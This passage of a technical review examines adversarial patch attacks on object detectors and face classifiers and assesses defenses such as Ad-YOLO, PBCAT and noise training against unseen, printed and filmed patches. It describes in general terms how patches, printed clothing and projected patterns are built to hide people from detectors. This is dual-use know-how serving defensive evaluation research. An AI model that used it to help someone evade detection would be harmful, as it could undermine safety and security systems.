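Ad-YOLO improved by 29 points on AdvTshirt but only 4 on AdvCloak, and both scores remain too low to rely on. It gained between 5.6 and 7.6 points on the five attacks in the training set. These gains are weak evidence of how it performs on unfamiliar patches, because the training and test data were split by image, and the test photographs probably carry patches that also appear in training.

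With the same data, SAC gained 67 points on AdvCloak and NAPGuard gained 21. On AdvTshirt, SAC gained about as much as Ad-YOLO, and NAPGuard gained less. The benefit of a wide collection therefore also depends on how a defense learns from it. SAC classifies each pixel as patch or not, while Ad-YOLO draws a box and assigns it to "patch" or one of its other classes. This may make Ad-YOLO more likely to mistake an unfamiliar pattern on a person's clothing for part of the person.

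Zheng and colleagues report an average improvement of 15.09 points across all 21 before-and-after pairs. SAC's improvement on AdvCloak accounts for more than a fifth of the total improvement. Ad-YOLO's average improvement is 9.5 points.

Zheng and colleagues also retrained Ad-YOLO on two older collections. GAP has 25 types of patch in 9,266 images, and Apricot has 60 types in 1,011 images.

| Ad-YOLO retrained on | AdvCloak | AdvTshirt |
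|---|---|---|
| Not retrained | 18.29 | 8.19 |
| Apricot | 14.43 | 17.31 |
| GAP | 21.04 | 29.83 |
| APDE | 22.36 | 37.53 |

Training on GAP gave roughly three quarters of the improvement from APDE on both unseen attacks, with a tenth as many images. Apricot has more types of patch than GAP, but training on it made Ad-YOLO worse on AdvCloak. The number of images per patch and the attacks used to make the patches seem to matter, as well as the number of patch types.

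### A patch with a different goal

All the patches above hide people. Zheng and colleagues also tested an appearing attack, which makes a detector report a person where there is only a patch. They optimized the patch on YOLOv2 and pasted it into images without people. In this test, a higher AP50 means the attack worked better.

Against YOLOv2, the attack scored 35.43 without a defense and 35.13 with Ad-YOLO. On the other five detectors, Ad-YOLO made the attack slightly more successful, for example raising its score from 10.59 to 13.25 on Faster R-CNN. PAD and NutNet reduced the score to zero on all six detectors. Zheng and colleagues explain that Ad-YOLO labels the patch "person" because it can still recognize pedestrians. If a defense misses the patch, it blanks nothing out, and the detector still reports a false person.

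### New patches from a familiar attack

AdvCloak and AdvTshirt differ from Ad-YOLO's training patches in both attack method and pattern. Two papers from 2026 report an easier test, which uses new patches from the same attack as the training patches.

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, trained classifiers to tell whether an image contains a patch. They took ten patches from a public collection and pasted each into 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from COCO. They used a pretrained network to extract features from each image, trained a simple classifier on the features of clean images and images with one of the patches, and tested it on that patch and the other nine.

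| Features and classifier | Test patches | COCO | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 with AdaBoost | same as in training | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Vision transformer with a classifier trained by SGD | the nine others | 79.9% | 76.9% |

These are the best combinations for each test. Guessing would score about 50%, so even the best classifier lost about two fifths of its advantage over guessing when the patch was new. The combination that was almost perfect on familiar patches was among those whose accuracy fell most on new ones. Kumar and Agarwal warn that such high accuracy on familiar patches can give a false sense of security.

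With the vision transformer, accuracy on the other nine patches on COCO ranged from 73% to 86%, depending on the training patch. Cutout and other standard augmentations changed accuracy by at most about two percentage points. One group made all ten patches to attack the same three networks, so a patch from a different attack would probably be harder to recognize.

Bayer and colleagues ran a similar test on detectors. For each of their hardened versions of YOLOv10, they made four test patches with the same settings as the training patches but left them out of training. Every hardened detector resisted new patches made against the original detector better than the original did. New patches made against the hardened detectors still reduced accuracy, and training on earlier patches recovered only part of the loss.

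Lee and colleagues likewise found that their patch-trained YOLOv5 still failed against newly optimized patches. A defense can therefore handle unseen patches and still fail against an attacker who optimizes a patch for it. Zheng and colleagues weakened Ad-YOLO with such an attack, but they give no score for it in the text.

The benchmark includes no detector trained, as in MAT and PBCAT, on patches generated against the current model during training. Zheng and colleagues could hardly have included PBCAT, which appeared at the same conference, but MAT was already four years old. The low scores for Ad-YOLO show that training on a fixed collection of patches leaves a detector vulnerable to other patches. Whether generating patches during training would reduce this vulnerability under the same 13 attacks is an open question. PBCAT provides some evidence that it would, since it raised scores against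 clothing textures that it had not trained on.

### Larger and smaller patches

Metzen and colleagues trained their Tiny ImageNet networks on 24 × 24 pixel patches and also attacked them with patches of other sizes. MAT was more accurate than every other method for all patches smaller than 40 × 40 pixels, a size that covers 39% of the image and has 2.8 times the area of the training patches.

The other networks were weak, with an accuracy of 9% or less at the training size, so MAT's lead over them is little evidence of how accurate it was on larger patches. At 40 × 40 pixels, some of the loss in accuracy is also unavoidable, because a patch of that size always covers the central 16 × 16 pixels of a 64 × 64 image, and often most of the object.

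Wu and colleagues found a similar margin with DOA, whose face networks still resisted patches 1.5 times as large as the training rectangles. In both cases, protection extended somewhat past the training size and then failed. Ad_YOLO+ also performed much worse when the patch covered half of the target. Training on larger patches is not a simple remedy, since Li and colleagues' detectors became less robust when the training patches were too large.

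Zheng and colleagues reported that defenses that locate and blank out patches were more accurate at locating larger patches, but the detectors then found fewer of the people. Blanking out a patch removes its pattern but leaves a hole where part of the person was. Larger patches leave larger holes, even if the defense locates them perfectly.

In simulated scenes, *AdvScene* (2026) found that larger patches generally succeeded more often against undefended YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector. Even the largest patches lost their effect at unfavorable distances and oblique angles. A patch shrinks in the image as the camera moves away, so a single printed patch appears at many sizes.

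A difference in size between training and test patches can also distort a test of new patterns. Bayer and colleagues trained their detectors on patches whose sides measured 75% to 90% of the shorter side of the person's box, then tested them on patches at 50%. The training patches therefore had 2.3 to 3.2 times the area of the test patches. They were placed at random within the box during training but in the center during the test. These differences, rather than the new patterns, may explain part of the accuracy that training failed to recover. Bayer and colleagues advise caution because they did not measure the effect of such mismatches.

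### Round, dog-shaped and cartoon patches

Training with DOA's rectangles had already protected face classifiers against adversarial glasses. For detectors, Zheng and colleagues compared five patch shapes. The table gives AP50 for the person class after each defense.

| Shape | Attack | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | T-SEA | 67.21 | 78.54 | 81.94 |
| Rectangle | AdvCloak | 18.29 | 52.21 | 64.14 |
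| Circle | AdvSticker | 61.35 | 75.49 | 83.12 |
| Dog | UPC | 69.38 | 74.09 | 82.83 |
| Cartoon figure | LAPs | 64.54 | 77.36 | 83.42 |

NAPGuard scored one to four points lower on the three irregular shapes than on the square. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to its marking patches with rectangular boxes and training only on rectangular patches. Ad-YOLO also marks patches with boxes, but it did slightly better on the dog shape than on the square.

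The rectangle has by far the lowest scores even though a box fits it exactly, so its shape cannot be the cause. Each shape came from a different attack, with its own pattern and strength, and AdvCloak is the clothing attack that Ad-YOLO could not learn to resist even after retraining. The table also lacks scores without a defense, which would show how much damage each patch does by itself.

Zheng and colleagues optimized the round patch to make the detector output "person", which would not hide anyone. Its score therefore gives little information about round patches that hide people.

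A fair comparison of patch shapes would keep the attack the same and change only the patch's outline. *AdvScene* did this on undefended detectors and found that round and square patches were about equally effective. Nobody seems to have run this test on a patch-trained detector. The existing evidence suggests that outline matters little, mainly because large differences in score have other explanations.

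### Several patches at once

An attacker can also wear more than one patch. Zheng and colleagues tested one, two and three T-SEA patches on two detectors.

| Detector | Defense | One patch | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | 32.20 | 29.83 | 27.14 |
| YOLOv3 | Ad-YOLO | 71.08 | 67.42 | 63.84 |
| YOLOv3 | NutNet | 87.42 | 84.04 | 82.09 |
| Faster R-CNN | None | 43.67 | 41.04 | 36.52 |
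| Faster R-CNN | Ad-YOLO | 73.07 | 69.34 | 65.70 |
| Faster R-CNN | NutNet | 86.12 | 83.57 | 81.42 |

Ad-YOLO lost about 7 points on each detector as the number of patches rose from one to three. The undefended detectors lost 5 and 7 points, so most of this loss probably occurs because the extra patches cover more of the person. Ad-YOLO raised YOLOv3's score by 39 points with one patch and 37 with three.

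The number of patches matters more for defenses with a formal guarantee. ObjectSeeker, which masks many possible patch locations, must fix the maximum number and size of patches in advance. On YOLOv3 it scored 69.16 with one patch and 68.91 with two, a smaller drop than any other defense except DetectorGuard, which also offers a guarantee. Zheng and colleagues give no score for three patches, but they note that the computation grows exponentially with the number of patches because the defense has to consider every combination of locations.

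### Positions that no attack trained on

Training on a patch in one fixed place left classifiers vulnerable to patches everywhere else, and random placement often missed the dangerous positions. The distribution-based training of Wei and colleagues aims to cover all the dangerous positions on a face. They based it on an experiment in which they tried a cartoon sticker at every point of a grid on 100 faces, against several face classifiers trained with different losses. The positions that fooled a classifier formed a few clusters on each face, and the clusters partly overlapped across classifiers.

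Training on one worst position per face can leave the other clusters of vulnerable positions unprotected, so the second network outputs a distribution with several peaks. RHDE, an attack that searches for a position by querying the classifier, succeeded on 12.9% of faces after training with one peak, 4.8% with three and 4.5% with five. Using more than five peaks brought no further gain.

None of the training methods used RHDE, so it is the fairest test of unfamiliar positions. The table gives the success rates of RHDE and of the attack that adapts a whole distribution of positions to its target, where lower rates mean a better defense.

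| Training | FaceNet, RHDE | FaceNet, distribution attack | ArcFace, RHDE | ArcFace, distribution attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 42.2% | 83.0% | 43.7% | 53.2% |
| Random positions | 21.2% | 31.4% | 12.8% | 2.2% |
| Generator of Li and Ji | 11.4% | 15.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Distribution of positions | 4.5% | 6.0% | 7.8% | 1.4% |

The paper's text gives 5.6% instead of 4.5% for RHDE on FaceNet, a difference too small to matter. Training on the distribution gave the best protection against RHDE on both networks. On ArcFace, the generator protected less well against RHDE than random placement did, although it had stopped nearly every attack that looked for the single best position within the distribution. So a network can resist the positions one search method finds and still be vulnerable to those another finds.

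The tests do not vary the sticker's pattern. The success rates on the normally trained networks match those for a single sticker in the paper's attack experiments, so the hardened networks were apparently tested against only that one. This matters because the positions where a sticker fools a network depend on its pattern. On CosFace, another face classifier, the distribution attack succeeded between 30% and 97% of the time, depending on which of four fixed patterns it used.

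Wei and colleagues also never let the sticker cover facial features, because a real system may first check that a live face is in front of the camera. Rao and colleagues similarly kept patches off the center of the image, which excluded 46% of the possible positions from both training and testing. Metzen and colleagues kept their patches off the traffic lights.

Such rules make sense for training, but they remove the positions that an attacker would try first. In the traffic-sign tests of Saxena and colleagues, a blank square over the center fooled a normally trained network at least half the time. An optimized patch in the same place can fool the network at least as often, because a blank square is one of the patterns it could take. The roughly 10% error that Rao and colleagues reported on traffic signs therefore applies only to stickers near the edge.

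Measuring the effect of a center patch on the networks would require testing them separately with a blank patch and an optimized patch at the same central positions. The error under the blank patch would measure the damage from hiding the symbol. Any additional error under the optimized patch would be damage that better training could still prevent.

In PBCAT, by contrast, Li and colleagues placed strong training patches only on objects and covered the background with just faint noise. Their detectors have not been tested against a patch on a wall beside a person.

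## Printed patches in front of a camera

Nearly every score for a trained defense so far comes from patches pasted digitally into images. A real attacker has to print the patch and hold it up to a camera, which weakens it in most comparisons but not all. Most developers of patch defenses cite this weakening to argue that a model that resists pasted patches will also resist printed ones, but only a handful of filmed tests include a model trained to resist attacks.

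### What printing and filming change

An attacker can't adjust a patch after printing it (*AdvScene*), so a single pattern has to work across changes in distance, angle and light.

Printers and cameras also alter the colors. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) printed patches on an industrial machine that costs about $35,000 and photographed them with three cameras. On average, 99.34% of the pixels differed from the digital patch. That figure counts changes of any size, and 78% of the pixels differed even between two photographs of an unchanging scene taken 30 seconds apart. The two cases differed more in the largest change to a single value, which averaged 221 brightness levels out of 255 for the printed patches and 75 for the repeated photographs.

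As the camera moves away, the photograph shows less of the patch's fine detail, because each camera pixel covers a larger piece of the patch and records the average color of that piece. If a patch of 300 × 300 pixels fills only 30 × 30 pixels of the photograph, each camera pixel averages 100 patch pixels, and a fine checkerboard of black and white turns into flat gray. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, note that viewing a patch at an angle mixes colors in the same way. A patch seen from 45 degrees to the side also looks only 71% as wide.

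Lighting reduces the contrast of a printed patch. *REAP*, a benchmark of patches on road signs, models this effect by turning each patch value $d$ into $\alpha d+\beta$, with a separate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each photographed sign. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, black becomes 0.1 and white becomes 0.6, which halves the contrast. Leaving this step out made the attacks look much stronger, lowering the mean average precision of two detectors by a further 15 and 17 points. Tilting the patch to match the sign mattered less.

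Cloth folds, and the same shirt sits differently on different people. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues smoothly warped their clothing patterns during optimization and shifted them at random within a tenth of the patterns' width and height.

### The argument from simulation to reality

In their paper on PBCAT, Li and colleagues say they consider tests in simulation sufficient because attacks usually succeed less often once printed, due to printing errors and changes in lighting. Wu and colleagues reasoned the same way about attacks with glasses and stickers.

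Let $D_{\text{print}}$ be the patterns that a printed patch can show the camera, $D_{\text{sim}}$ the patterns open to the simulated attacker, and $C$ the scenes that the camera films. If $D_{\text{sim}}$ contains everything in $D_{\text{print}}$, then

$$\max_{d\in D_{\text{print}}}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim C}\,L(\theta,A(d,x),y)\;\le\;\max_{d\in D_{\text{sim}}}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim C}\,L(\theta,A(d,x),y).$$

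This explains why faded colors alone don't threaten the argument. If a printer turns a value of 0.9 into 0.7, the simulated attacker could have chosen 0.7 from the start. But a developer can't measure the right-hand side. The developer runs a particular search on a particular set of test images, so the conclusion needs three premises:

1. The simulated attacker has every option that a real attacker has.
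2. The search finds the most harmful pattern, or one close to it.
3. Apart from the patch, the defended model handles the camera's pictures as well as it handles the test images.

Researchers often rely on this argument without stating it. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tests detectors and vision-language models with patches that a program pastes onto people. It explains that "physical" refers to the kind of attacker and that all the patches are digital.

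### How much weaker a patch becomes

Biton and colleagues attacked two undefended detectors on five objects, including a cup, a bottle and a stop sign. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a simulated patch and 0.90 with the same patch printed. The printed patch lowered confidence less than a quarter as much as the simulated one.

*REAP* reaches a similar conclusion for patch-trained detectors, although it renders patches onto road signs in street photographs instead of filming printed ones. It uses 14,651 signs and matches each patch to the sign's angle and light. It also photographs 44 pairs of signs, with and without a real patch, but only to check the rendering. It compares the results with a simpler simulation that pastes a drawn sign onto a photograph and turns it by up to 15 degrees. It trains the hardened detectors with five-step PGD, starting each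 search from the previous epoch's patch.

The table covers only signs that the detector found without a patch, and gives the share it missed or mislabeled when patches were added. The small patch measures 10 × 10 inches, and the large attack uses two patches of 10 × 20 inches.

| Detector | Training | Small, simple | Small, realistic | Large, simple | Large, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Normal | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
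| Faster R-CNN | On patches | 43.9% | 5.1% | 98.8% | 53.6% |
| YOLOF | Normal | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| YOLOF | On patches | 73.4% | 12.7% | 98.9% | 64.3% |
| DINO | Normal | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| DINO | On patches | 22.6% | 0.1% | 52.7% | 4.3% |

The simple simulation overstated the attack's success in every row, as expected. But it was a poor guide to which types of sign were most at risk, because success rates in the two simulations showed no clear relationship across types.

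The realistic figures may overstate how well the defense works, because each patch had to work on every sign of its type. Small patches made for a single sign raised the attack success rate on the hardened Faster R-CNN from 5.1% to 16.0%. In a version of the benchmark with 100 types of sign, the hardened DINO missed 9.4% of the signs without a patch but only 1.8% of those with a small one. The benchmark's designers suspect overfitting to some of the patches, and DINO may have learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign.

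Printing doesn't weaken every patch. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* describes patches on a car's roof and in strips on the ground around it, filmed from about 40 meters up. In simulation, the roof patch cut the detector's objectness score by 73% and the strips cut it by 86%. When printed, the roof patch cut it by 66% to 80%, but the strips cut it by only 25% and 57%. The simulated and printed measurements average the scores differently, but the roof patch lost little or no effectiveness.

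The paper presents this as a reversal, with the strips strongest in simulation and the roof patch strongest in print, but that depends on the measure. By mean average precision, the roof patch was already slightly stronger in simulation, reducing the detector's score to 5.98%, compared with 7.46% for the strips. A developer who chose training patches only by their simulated effect on objectness would have trained against the layout that was weaker in print.

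### Options that the simulation leaves out

A real attacker can do things that a simulation doesn't include. Biton and colleagues used a projector instead of a sticker. Their program projects a patch onto the object, photographs the scene, updates the patch from the photograph and repeats, so the search takes place under the light and colors that will reach the detector.

They tested this on a potted plant, using a patch 4 centimeters square. The table gives each detector's confidence score for the plant, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

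| Detector | No patch | Simulated | Printed | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| RetinaNet | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| SSD | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.41 |

The printed sticker had almost no effect, but the projected patch beat the simulated one on all three detectors. Part of its advantage comes from light that spills beyond the patch, which no simulated patch could produce. The attacker needs a clear view of an object that stays still. The test covered one plant in a laboratory and detectors without defenses, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a real attack is always weaker than a simulated one.

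The assumption that the search finds the strongest patch also fails in some cases. Bagley and colleagues optimized patches against YOLOv2 and measured its average precision for people, with the clean score set to 100. The patch of Thys and colleagues lowered the score to 24.97. Removing the term that keeps colors printable gave the attacker more freedom but produced a weaker patch, with a score of 44.60. Restricting the patch to small areas of uniform color lowered the score to 16.28. A perfect search would never do worse with more freedom, so the usual attack had missed stronger patterns.

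### Clothes made for a hardened detector

Zhang and colleagues ran the most informative printed test of an adversarially trained detector, the Faster R-CNN trained on faint noise rather than patches. They printed their adversarial patterns on cloth, had shirts and trousers made from it, and filmed two people turning in a circle in these clothes. An attack succeeded in a frame if the detector drew no box around the person with both confidence and IoU above 0.5.

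The first three columns of numbers give the success rates of the printed attacks, so lower is better for the defender. The last column gives AP50 in simulation for the clothes made against three detectors together, where higher is better.

| Defense | Clothes made for undefended detector | Clothes made for noise-trained detector | Clothes made for three detectors | Same clothes, simulated AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
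| None | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% | 0.2 |
| Noise training | 5.5% | 76.6% | 64.8% | 11.1 |
| LGS | 28.1% | 78.9% | 82.8% | 1.2 |
| Jedi | 78.9% | 83.6% | 87.5% | 17.2 |

Noise training stopped almost every attack from clothes designed for the undefended detector, but clothes designed for the noise-trained detector hid the wearer in three quarters of the frames. A filmed test therefore gives little evidence of how well a defense works unless the attacker designed the print to defeat that defense.

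This attack's success in simulation did carry over to print, but the ranking of the defenses did so less well. Jedi had the best simulated score against the clothes made for three detectors, but came fifth of nine in print, behind LGS, which had failed almost completely in simulation. Zhang and colleagues attribute Jedi's good simulated score to the limited realism of the 3D rendering.

In the same test, the clothes became less effective as the person moved farther from the camera, except against noise training and Jedi. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the noise-trained detector is poor at finding small objects, which would cause misses whatever the person wore. They give no miss rate for ordinary clothes at the same distances, so it is unknown how many of the misses the pattern caused. Either way, any accuracy lost through the training helps an attacker.

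The experiment is small. All the success rates are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each was computed from 128 frames, and frames of the same two people in the same clothes are not independent. Even so, the difference between 5.5% and 76.6% is far too large to be chance.

### The filmed tests of Ad-YOLO and PBCAT

Ji and colleagues tested Ad-YOLO on camera in two scenes, with people wearing printed patches on their chests. They chose the patches at random from the 40 they had kept out of training. The paper shows four pairs of pictures in which YOLOv2 misses the person and Ad-YOLO finds both the person and the patch. These pictures show that Ad-YOLO can work through a camera, but the paper gives no detection rates. The patches also targeted earlier models rather than Ad-YOLO, so the pictures don't show whether it works against an attacker who knows about the patch class.

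Li and colleagues tested PBCAT on four videos from the designers of AdvTexture and AdvCaT, in which people wear the two kinds of adversarial clothing indoors and outdoors. The normal Faster R-CNN often misses these people. The version trained with PBCAT finds them "in most frames", though Li and colleagues give no count.

These outfits came from earlier projects, so their designers presumably weren't trying to fool PBCAT. The noise-trained detector also did very well against clothes made for another model. The videos therefore can't show whether PBCAT is better than noise training, or how well PBCAT would do against the strongest outfit designed to fool it.

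### Thirty printed patches

Zheng and colleagues filmed the widest range of patches. They printed 30 types and recorded 540 frames with an iPhone 16 Pro at distances of 3, 6 and 9 meters, angles from −90 to 90 degrees and five light levels.

With distance, the attacks weakened and average precision for people rose from about 60% to 85%. The attacks also weakened in brighter light. The defenses scored 30% to 50% lower when the patch faced within about 30 degrees of the camera than at other angles. Averaging scores over a wide range of angles therefore overstates how well a defense works against someone who walks straight toward the camera.

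PAD nearly matched the best defense in simulation but fell behind many others against printed patches. It still found and removed the patches, but it often mistook people for patches and blanked them out too. The defense worked less well on the new photographs even though the attack was no stronger, a possibility that the argument from simulation leaves out.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that defenses with good digital scores, except PAD, generally also work against printed patches. Their data support this only roughly. They have 540 frames for 30 patches, and an average of 18 frames per patch is too few to cover every combination of distance, angle and light. They show the scores of individual defenses only in charts. As in their digital tests, they use Ad-YOLO only to locate patches, so the filmed frames don't test a patch-trained person detector.

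### Patches built for distance and partial views

Attackers are also making patches that keep working when seen through a camera. Bagley and colleagues designed the areas of uniform color in their patches to keep their structure when the patch appears smaller in the picture. They showed the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures and tested them at distances of 2 to 9 meters and angles of up to 45 degrees to either side. Their patches usually worked better than the older one, but all the patches tended to weaken with distance, and the results were erratic. In these physical tests, patches made for YOLOv2 worked too poorly on other detectors for the results to be worth reporting.

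*Robust Adversarial Patch for Object Detection Using Self-Similarity for Multiscale Attacks* (2026) addresses blur at long range and cropping at short range, where the camera may capture only part of the patch. It uses a self-similar pattern, whose small parts resemble the whole, so a blurred or cropped view can still contain a working version of the patch. The method also simulates blur during optimization. The paper reports that the patches remained effective in physical tests under changing light, motion and viewing angle.

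*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test filmed from a car moving at about 7 kilometers per hour toward a pedestrian with a sheet of A4 paper on the chest. The detector found the person with confidence above 0.9 when the paper was blank and missed them when the patch was printed on it. Most filmed tests lack a blank-sheet control, which is useful because it separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the body.

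### Defenses without a printed test

DOA, MAT and the position-searching method of Rao and colleagues seem never to have been tested against a printed patch. Li and colleagues list DOA among the defenses whose designers evaluated them only in simulation. Zhang and colleagues list MAT and Rao's method among defenses with only digital tests, although they also include Ad-YOLO, overlooking its two filmed scenes. The patch-trained detectors in *REAP* have been tested only against rendered patches.

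Ad-YOLO and PBCAT have been tested in front of a camera, but apparently never against a printed patch made to defeat them. No one seems to have tested the newer patches designed to work at a distance on a patch-trained model either. Such a model might resist them well, because training on optimized patches also covers coarse patterns. But the printed clothes that defeated the noise-trained detector show that an attack can be much more effective when it is made against the finished defense.
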